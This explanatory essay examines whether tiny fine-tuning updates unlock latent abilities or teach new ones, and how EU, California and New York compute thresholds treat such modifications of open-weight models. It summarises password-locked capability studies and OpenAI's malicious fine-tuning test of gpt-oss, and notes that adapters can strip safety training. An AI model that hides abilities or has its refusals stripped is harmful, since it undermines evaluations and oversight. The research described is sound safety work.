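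Fine-tuning may hide an ability only superficially, which would make it unusually easy to bring back. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with 18-million-parameter models and an invented task. The model reads two function names and four digits, then applies the functions in order. In their example, the first function turns 1 6 1 8 into 0 9 0 7, and the second turns that into 0 0 7 9. Without the password, the locked model treats 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing.

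The researchers taught some models all the functions first and the lock afterwards. Other models learned both together from random starting weights, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent. The number of demonstrations was still small, but the comparison shows that the amount of data needed to restore an ability depends on how it was hidden, as well as on whether it is there.

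Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model's hidden ability may be more "salient" than a natural one, meaning relatively likely to surface. The locked model was specially trained to do the task well and only has to stop checking for the password. An ordinary base model's reasoning skills may be scattered through what it learned from many kinds of text.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its activations, and that simple tools can reveal the subject from those biases. Researchers usually make their test models with this kind of fine-tuning. If locking an ability leaves a similarly strong trace, that trace may be an easy target for later training, one that natural latent abilities don't offer. Minder and colleagues did not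 test this.

### Training 10 to 10,000 random parameters

Password experiments show how few examples can restore an ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025) tested how few trained parameters are enough. They fine-tuned models while letting only a random selection of parameters change. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

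A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered. As an illustration, suppose that 100 parameters recover half the gap and 10,000 recover 95%, and that the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters n. Then

gap recovered = 1 / (1 + (100/n)^0.64)

On this curve, 10 parameters recover about 19% of the gap and 1,000 recover about 81%. Going from 95% to 99% takes about 130,000 parameters, 13 times as many as the first 95%. The first half of a gain can therefore take very few parameters even if the rest takes many. The gains in Kulkarni and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs level off similarly.

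The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and it persisted when the models had more computation when answering. That makes it a useful baseline for how small an update can be. But the study was designed to measure elicitation, so its parameter counts can't by themselves show that an absent ability would need more parameters. The curve is also smooth, with no obvious point where elicitation ends and teaching begins. If learning the answer format accounts for much of the first half of the curve, which takes few parameters, the later part is more informative about the ability itself.

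The counts are upper limits on how many parameters are necessary, because a better selection, such as the Fisher ranking of Zhang and colleagues, might need fewer. However, *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) found that training a random selection of a model's parameters was competitive with LoRA when both trained a similar number. Evidently, training any of many different small sets of parameters can work. This could be because the model already has the ability, or because a large model can be changed in many ways to perform a task.

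### Counting bits for elicited and taught tasks

*Bits That Count* (2026) directly compares elicitation with teaching. It uses excess description length (EDL), which measures how much generalizable information a model takes from its training data. The models are Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B with 1 billion. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction-following and multi-step reasoning. The name TinyStories-1B suggests that the model was trained only on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories. If so, it is a good example of a model that lacks most of these abilities.

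Elicited tasks needed orders of magnitude less information than taught tasks to reach comparable performance. A few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large share of the performance the model could achieve. The EDL curves also had the shapes Donoway and colleagues had predicted. The information absorbed per token fell steadily for elicited tasks, but rose before falling for taught ones.

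These curves would prove little if the researchers had also used them to decide which tasks were elicited. In the most important experiment, they avoided this problem by teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, before measuring how much information it needed for the target task. The task then changed from the pattern of teaching to the pattern of elicitation, and the information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

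This experiment is close to ideal because it compares learning the same task with and without earlier training that the researchers controlled. It is strong evidence that a model's existing knowledge can greatly reduce the information it needs to learn a task. In another control, the researchers randomly reassigned the training labels, and EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

It is less clear that the task that took less to learn was pure elicitation. Donoway and colleagues say the model was first trained on "related tasks", and a related skill may be only a component of the one being tested, just as division is one step in Euclid's algorithm. The pattern of elicitation may therefore mean that the model already had the ability, or that it had most of the parts and quickly learned to combine them. Testing the model on several related skills, each a little further from the one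 it learned, would show how close the earlier skill has to be.

Learning an answer format can also make teaching look like elicitation. A model that has to learn both a format and a new skill may learn the format first. During that stage, the information absorbed per example falls, as it does in elicitation. It rises only when the model starts to learn the skill, so researchers who stop with too little data would see only the fall.

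### When adapters fall short

*Bits That Count* also gives a rule for predicting when LoRA and similar methods will do worse than full fine-tuning, based on the EDL of a training run divided by the number of trainable parameters. The ratio at which performance began to drop significantly was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicited tasks and more than 1 bit per parameter for taught ones.

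The table applies these limits to two invented tasks. It gives the smallest number of trainable parameters needed to match full fine-tuning, using exactly 1 bit per parameter as the limit for teaching.

| Task | EDL | Limit, in bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | 100 bits | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Taught | 1,000,000 bits | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The first row agrees well with the 2025 study, in which training thousands to tens of thousands of random parameters recovered 95% of the gap. The second row matters more for the argument from small updates. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, so by this rule it could match full fine-tuning on a taught task with an EDL of up to about 3 million bits. One would therefore expect a rank-1 adapter to keep up with full fine-tuning both when training elicits an existing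 ability and when it teaches something of moderate size.

At 1 bit per parameter, a 13-parameter update could match full fine-tuning only on a taught task that needs no more than about 13 bits, or somewhat more if the true limit is higher. This supports the usual interpretation of the smallest updates, but the limits come from supervised fine-tuning, while the 13-parameter result came from reinforcement learning. The limits also predict where an adapter begins to fall behind full fine-tuning, so a smaller adapter could still teach part of an ability.

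The limit per parameter is lower for elicitation, which is surprising because each parameter might be expected to achieve more when the model already has the ability. Donoway and colleagues suggest that an elicited task has little new structure for the parameters to store. That explains why the ratio is usually low, but not why performance drops when it rises slightly. They say the theoretical basis for the limits is still an open question. Perhaps an update needs a minimum number of parameters to reach the relevant parts of the model, however little information each parameter carries.

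### Teaching something the model never had

Teaching a model an invented word is one way to make sure it has something new to learn. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes training 4,096 parameters to give a made-up word such as "~kidmode" a meaning. A LoRA adapter for a comparable task, making answers short, had about 3.4 million trained parameters. The model learned to explain things as if to a child when a prompt contained "~kidmode", and it gave an ordinary technical explanation when a prompt contained "not ~kidmode".

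Language models can usually write for children when asked in plain English, so only the word was new. The experiment therefore shows that a small update can attach a new name to an existing ability, but it doesn't test whether such an update could add the ability.

Random content is a better test because it can't have been in the model beforehand. The rank-4 adapter of Tan and colleagues and the single vector in *Harnessing the Latent Space* both stored random content, so a small update can add something new.

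However, repeating random content doesn't require the model to solve problems it hasn't seen, as a skill does. The best evidence that a restricted update can teach a skill is still that low-dimensional and low-rank training works on networks with random starting weights. This doesn't show how small an update could teach a new skill to a pretrained language model, which has many useful components to build on.

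The function task of Greenblatt and colleagues would be a good test of this. One model would learn all 32 functions but use 16 of them only when given a password, and another would get no examples of what those 16 do. Both would give the same answers without the password. Researchers could then fine-tune each model by training only 10, 100 or 1,000 parameters.

Even the second model might need only a small update, judging by the number of bits it would have to learn. In the printed example, the first function appears to replace each digit with another (1 becomes 0, 6 becomes 9 and 8 becomes 7). There are about 3.6 million one-to-one ways to replace the ten digits, so choosing one takes 22 bits. If all 16 missing functions were of this kind, they would take about 350 bits. At 2 bits per trained parameter, that is about 175 parameters, close to the number that recovered half the gap for abilities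 thought to be latent.

If a few hundred parameters could teach a model all 16 functions, the number of parameters would be a poor guide to whether it already had an ability. Inferring from a small update that the ability was already there would be much safer if teaching the functions took tens of thousands of parameters and unlocking them took ten. We can't predict from the bit count which would happen, because training may fail to find a small update even if one exists.

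### From short answers to long reasoning traces

The clearest of these results concern short answers or worked solutions of moderate length, and they may not apply to reasoning traces of thousands of tokens. With a long trace, most of what a model learns to predict is wording. If training improves the prediction of a 5,000-token trace by 0.1 bits per token, the improvement totals 500 bits, while an AIME answer contains only about 10. The total EDL would then mainly reflect the style of the trace.

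Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the final answer. This would leave out the wording, but also the checking and backtracking, which may be the new part of the ability. A model may also get better at prediction without getting better at solving problems. In the 29-trace experiment, the small Qwen models had learned something that generalizes, as measured by EDL, but had not learned how to reason.

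EDL also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so the smallest reasoning updates are still outside the best-controlled comparison.

The password experiments on MATH test something closer to reasoning, because the models had to write out their solutions. They make it plausible that a very small amount of training can restore a multi-step skill. But the locked model already had the complete skill, and one phrase in the prompt could switch it on. The evidence from base models is more mixed. The opening word "To" worked much like a password for a Qwen model, while the backtracking signal in Llama's base model had no similar effect until after fine-tuning, which looks more like part of the ability was missing.

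Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as possessing an ability only if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks for a professional translation is reasonable, for example, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability. So a model lacks any ability that no prompt can bring out, even if a tiny amount of fine-tuning produces it. Li and Liu would count the same case as elicitation if the behaviour was reachable within their budget of sampling, search and training. The two definitions can therefore give opposite answers about the same base model and 13-parameter update.

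A closer test for long reasoning would take a model that already writes long traces and lock it by training it to imitate one that doesn't. Researchers could compare it with a model of the same size whose pretraining data contained no worked solutions with checking or backtracking. If training on one trace, or updating a few hundred parameters, produced long reasoning in the locked model but not in the other, the small updates found in ordinary models would be much better evidence that the ability came from pretraining.

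## Cheap upgrades and the rules for modified open models

Anyone who has a model's published weights can train an adapter for it and share the adapter as a separate file, without the model. Other people can then load it onto their own copies and switch it on or off. Most laws on general-purpose models use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, to decide which models and developers they cover. Training an adapter can greatly raise a model's reasoning scores while adding almost nothing to that number.

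### What an adapter costs to train and share

An adapter stored in bf16 uses two bytes per trained parameter. The table compares three updates with the models they belong to. The last row assumes an adapter on every attention and MLP matrix.

| Update | Trained numbers | Size of the update | Size of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLoRA, Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 26 bytes | 15 GB |
| Rank 1, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 million | 6 MB | 16 GB |
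| Rank 64, Qwen2.5-32B | 537 million | 1.1 GB | 65 GB |

Training is cheap too. In the Tina project, Wang and colleagues trained their five main adapters for between $15 and $84 each. They quote $9 for the best checkpoint, but that is the cost only if one already knows when to stop. Training that adapter to the end of its run and testing every checkpoint cost $31, including $17 for testing. Wang and colleagues estimate that $9 is a 260-fold saving over earlier projects, which falls to about 75-fold at $31.

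Even full fine-tuning costs little when the training set is small. In January 2025, NovaSky, the Berkeley team behind the study by Li and colleagues, reported training every weight of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 reasoning traces. The run took 19 hours on eight H100 GPUs and cost about $450.

These prices exclude the most expensive inputs, which are the pretrained model and the stronger model that generated the traces. Other companies paid for both and released them for free.

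One computer can hold a single copy of the model and many adapters, and select an adapter for each request. Wang and colleagues mention this as a way to turn reasoning on and off without storing a second model. Adapters can also weaken a model's safety training, so that it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse.

### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

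The Act doesn't settle when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), an outsider becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model.

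If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission gives three reasons for shifting duties to the modifier above this line:

- Regulators and companies that build on the model may need to know how it has changed.
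- A modification of this size probably used a lot of data, which matters for copyright.
- The original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how the modification would change the systemic risk.

A modifier that crosses the threshold must provide documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary, but these need to cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also assess and reduce that risk and notify the Commission.

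If a modification falls below the threshold, nobody becomes the provider of the modified version. A company that sells a product built on a lightly fine-tuned model has only the duties of an AI system provider, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. But if the original developer does the same fine-tuning, the Commission counts it as part of the original model's lifecycle. A provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing the model throughout that lifecycle.

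The rule is less clear when a modification uses little compute but has a large effect. It concerns significant change, and the one-third figure is only indicative, so the European Commission could in principle treat a powerful adapter as a significant change. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and identifies those circumstances with the one-third threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

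The rules for counting compute also favour training on another model's traces, because they exclude the compute used to train the teacher model and to generate publicly available traces. Much of what makes a reasoning trace useful comes from training the teacher, so the count can leave out most of the compute behind an upgrade.

By contrast, a provider that merges existing weights must include the compute that trained them when it estimates the model's cumulative compute. The Commission doesn't address adding a published task vector, but if the same rule applied to modifications, the addition would count for as much compute as the fine-tuning that produced the vector, even though it takes almost none itself.

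These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

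The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices and clarifications of scope. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus also gives the EU's AI Office sole oversight of AI systems whose provider, or a related company, made the underlying model. Those systems wouldn't normally include ones from a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model. The Commission can revise the one-third test without new legislation because the test is in the guidelines rather than the Act.

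### How far 17,000 traces fall below one third

The Commission's formula for estimating the training compute of a large language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion parameters, and its developer, Alibaba, reports about 18 trillion tokens of pretraining. That gives

6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) = 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

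and a third of this is 1.2 × 10²⁴.

For fine-tuning, suppose there are 17,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each and the model trains on them three times. The length is a round figure. After training on a similar set, the model of Li and colleagues wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH500 and 16,000 on AIME. The compute is

6 × (32.5 × 10⁹) × (17,000 × 10,000 × 3) = 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations

One third of the original model's training compute is about 12,000 times this amount. Training a LoRA adapter takes about two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, so for an adapter the ratio is about 18,000.

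The Commission also accepts hardware-based estimates, which multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. NovaSky's run used eight chips for 68,400 seconds. Using the Commission's figures for this type of chip, a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% use, the run took 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The one-third threshold is 4,300 times higher. Even if the chips had run at full speed, the threshold would still be over 2,000 times higher than the run's total.

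A run that reached the threshold would train on about 6 trillion tokens, or 200 million traces of 10,000 tokens, each used three times. At NovaSky's price and the hardware estimate above, it would cost about $2 million. Only a well-funded company is likely to reach the threshold, and it would need far more reasoning traces than any study described here has used.

If Alibaba had published too little for anyone to estimate the original compute, the fallback threshold for this model would be 3.3 × 10²², which is 35 times lower. NovaSky's run would still be more than 100 times below it, but some larger projects might exceed it. A developer that keeps its training details secret can therefore lower the threshold for everyone who modifies its model.

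### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards that total (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

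The duties fall on "frontier developers", who train such models or start training them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, are classed separately as "large frontier developers", according to the National Law Review. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

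Counting later training toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations stops a developer from staying under it by splitting training into stages. This makes no practical difference to an adapter for a model like Qwen2.5-32B, whose pretraining took about a twenty-eighth of that amount. If a small company adds an adapter to a model already above the threshold, it is uncertain whether the company has "trained" a frontier model, because someone else performed nearly all of the operations. Even if it has, it would count as a large developer only if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

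An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, set a separate compute threshold for developers who modify existing models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the threshold was 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning on a covered model, close to a third of 10²⁶. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no equivalent threshold.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, so it could have applied to some models trained on a frontier model's reasoning traces. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law drops the cost test and the distillation clause and copies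 California's definition almost word for word.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Davis Polk adds that federal policy may affect state AI laws.

| | Does fine-tuning compute count? | Who has the duties? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Yes. An outsider normally needs more than a third of the original compute. | The original provider, and any modifier above the line | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
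| California, SB 53 | Yes, towards 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers, with a separate category above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, towards 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers, with safety protocols required of large ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Whether compute is the right test

Compute thresholds are practical because developers can check them before training starts. The European Commission chose compute for its definition of a general-purpose model partly because it is fairly easy to estimate, and accepts an error of up to 30%. A hobbyist whose run uses thousands of times less compute than the threshold doesn't need a careful estimate. The Commission also argues that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Supporters of SB 53 make a similar case,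 and a California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" aimed at developers who use an extraordinary amount of computing power.

A test based on capabilities would be much more demanding, because someone would have to evaluate each modified model. In Tina's best run, evaluation cost more than training, even though it used only maths and science questions with known answers. Tests for dangerous abilities cost more and need experts. If everyone who trained a $9 adapter had to run them, few would publish their adapters.

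Critics reply that compute is a poor guide to the effects of fine-tuning. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge, commenting on the guidelines, objects that fine-tuning on modest amounts of data has already changed the capabilities of open models quickly. The reasoning studies support this. Training on 17,000 R1 traces more than tripled a Qwen model's AIME score with a few thousandths of one per cent of its pretraining compute, and Tülu 3 gained even more from an already trained update, with no new training.

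The Commission's reasoning leaves room for this objection. It expects a modification above one third to change a model significantly, which may well be true, but that doesn't mean a smaller modification won't. The Commission also argues for a relative threshold because training on a fixed amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. This is a reason to think a relative threshold treats models of different sizes fairly, but it doesn't show how much the training changes them. The Commission does accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and has said that its approach may change as the technology develops.

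How much harm this gap allows depends on what the upgrade gives people that they couldn't already get. A model trained on another model's traces usually approaches its teacher's abilities, and anyone who wanted those abilities could often have used the teacher directly. The upgrade matters more if the teacher is a closed model that refuses dangerous requests, or if the upgraded model runs on hardware that only its operator can monitor.

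One alternative is to put the duty on the original developer. SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor lightly modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Supporters of this approach argue that the original developer has the money, the staff and the best knowledge of the model, and makes the irreversible decision to publish the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from the fact that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

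Supporters of open models object that this makes developers answer for what strangers do. In *Fortune* in August 2024, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that developers can't predict every use of a model, and that SB 1047 would discourage them from sharing their work. The freedom to modify is also central to what these supporters want to protect, and is one of the four freedoms in the definition of open source AI that the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) upholds. A model qualifies for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions only if its licence lets anyone modify it, so a European developer can't keep those exemptions and also forbid adapters.

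Fei-Fei Li's objection is strongest against making developers liable for every misuse. It is weaker against a duty to test, because developers would only have to investigate a few serious dangers before release, not foresee everything.

Others would regulate what people do with models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, argued for this approach in his newsletter *The Batch* in 2024, when he opposed SB 1047. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate the bomb. Such rules leave researchers and hobbyists alone. They work best when the user is a company that regulators can identify and fine. They are least effective when the user is already willing to break the law and the harm is too large to repair.

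Rules for hosting sites would act before a harmful adapter spreads. The Commission currently treats the person who uploads a model to a repository as the model's provider, not the company that runs the repository. A site could remove adapters that people report, which would make them harder for casual users to find. But an adapter of a few megabytes is small enough to email, and a site can't tell what an adapter does without loading it onto the right model and testing the result.

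### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI published a test of fine-tuned weights when it released gpt-oss, its family of open-weight reasoning models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a lot of computing power. They call their method malicious fine-tuning.

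OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They compared the result with other open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

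The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of capability in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. Wallace and colleagues report that these results contributed to the decision to release the weights, and they suggest that other developers use the method.

This is much more informative than testing the released model alone, since a refusal can hide an ability that fine-tuning would expose. It also partly answers the objection that developers can't foresee what others will do, because OpenAI only had to train the model at least as well as an attacker could, not predict each attacker's plan.

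The result still depends on what OpenAI tried. A better training set or method could produce a more capable model, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer. The comparison also dates from 2025, and people can still fine-tune the same weights in December 2026 with newer methods and traces from much stronger models.

EU rules already encourage tests like this for the largest models. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, calls for providers of models with systemic risk to bring out a model's abilities as fully as current techniques allow. Those techniques include fine-tuning, and providers should match what people who misuse the model could realistically do. These provisions don't cover smaller open models such as Qwen2.5-32B, which is below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, unless the Commission designates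 them as posing such a risk.

### What the original developer could have measured

The case for having the original developer test a model is strongest when fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had, because the developer could have found it before release with the same weights and at similar cost. The developer would also find it hard to claim that the change was unforeseeable, and unforeseeability is one of the Commission's reasons for moving duties to whoever modifies the model.

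Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct shows how this might work. Alibaba released it in September 2024, about four months before DeepSeek released R1, so Alibaba couldn't have trained it on R1's traces. But before release it could have run the repeated-sampling test of Li and colleagues, which needs an answer key but no training. In that test, the original model matched the fine-tuned one within 16 tries. Alibaba would have learned roughly how well the model might routinely perform after a later upgrade, without knowing that the upgrade would use R1's traces.

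Repeated sampling is less useful for tasks without an answer key, including many dangerous ones. An evaluator can check a competition answer quickly, but may need an expert and a laboratory to judge whether any of 16 proposed procedures would work. Fine-tuning the model before the test avoids some of this difficulty, because the evaluator has to judge only its best attempt.

If fine-tuning instead teaches an ability that the model lacked, the developer could test the original weights properly and still find no sign of it. The ability may come from private data that only the modifier has, or from a teacher model that didn't exist when the original was released. A duty would then fit better with whoever supplied the missing knowledge, which could be the modifier or the company whose model wrote the traces. The one-third test won't reliably identify such a case, because teaching an ability can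 also take little compute.

A developer may be able to report something useful without deciding which kind of training it has run. It could fine-tune its model on a dangerous task with budgets such as $10, $1,000 and $100,000 and publish how far each one raises the score, or report how much the model had to learn from the data, using a measure such as EDL. A regulator could then compare what the ability costs with what the people it worries about can spend. The results would become outdated as training methods improve, so the developer would have to repeat the test. If a test gave a bad result after release, it would be too late to withdraw the weights. The Commission can order a provider to take a model off the EU market, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.
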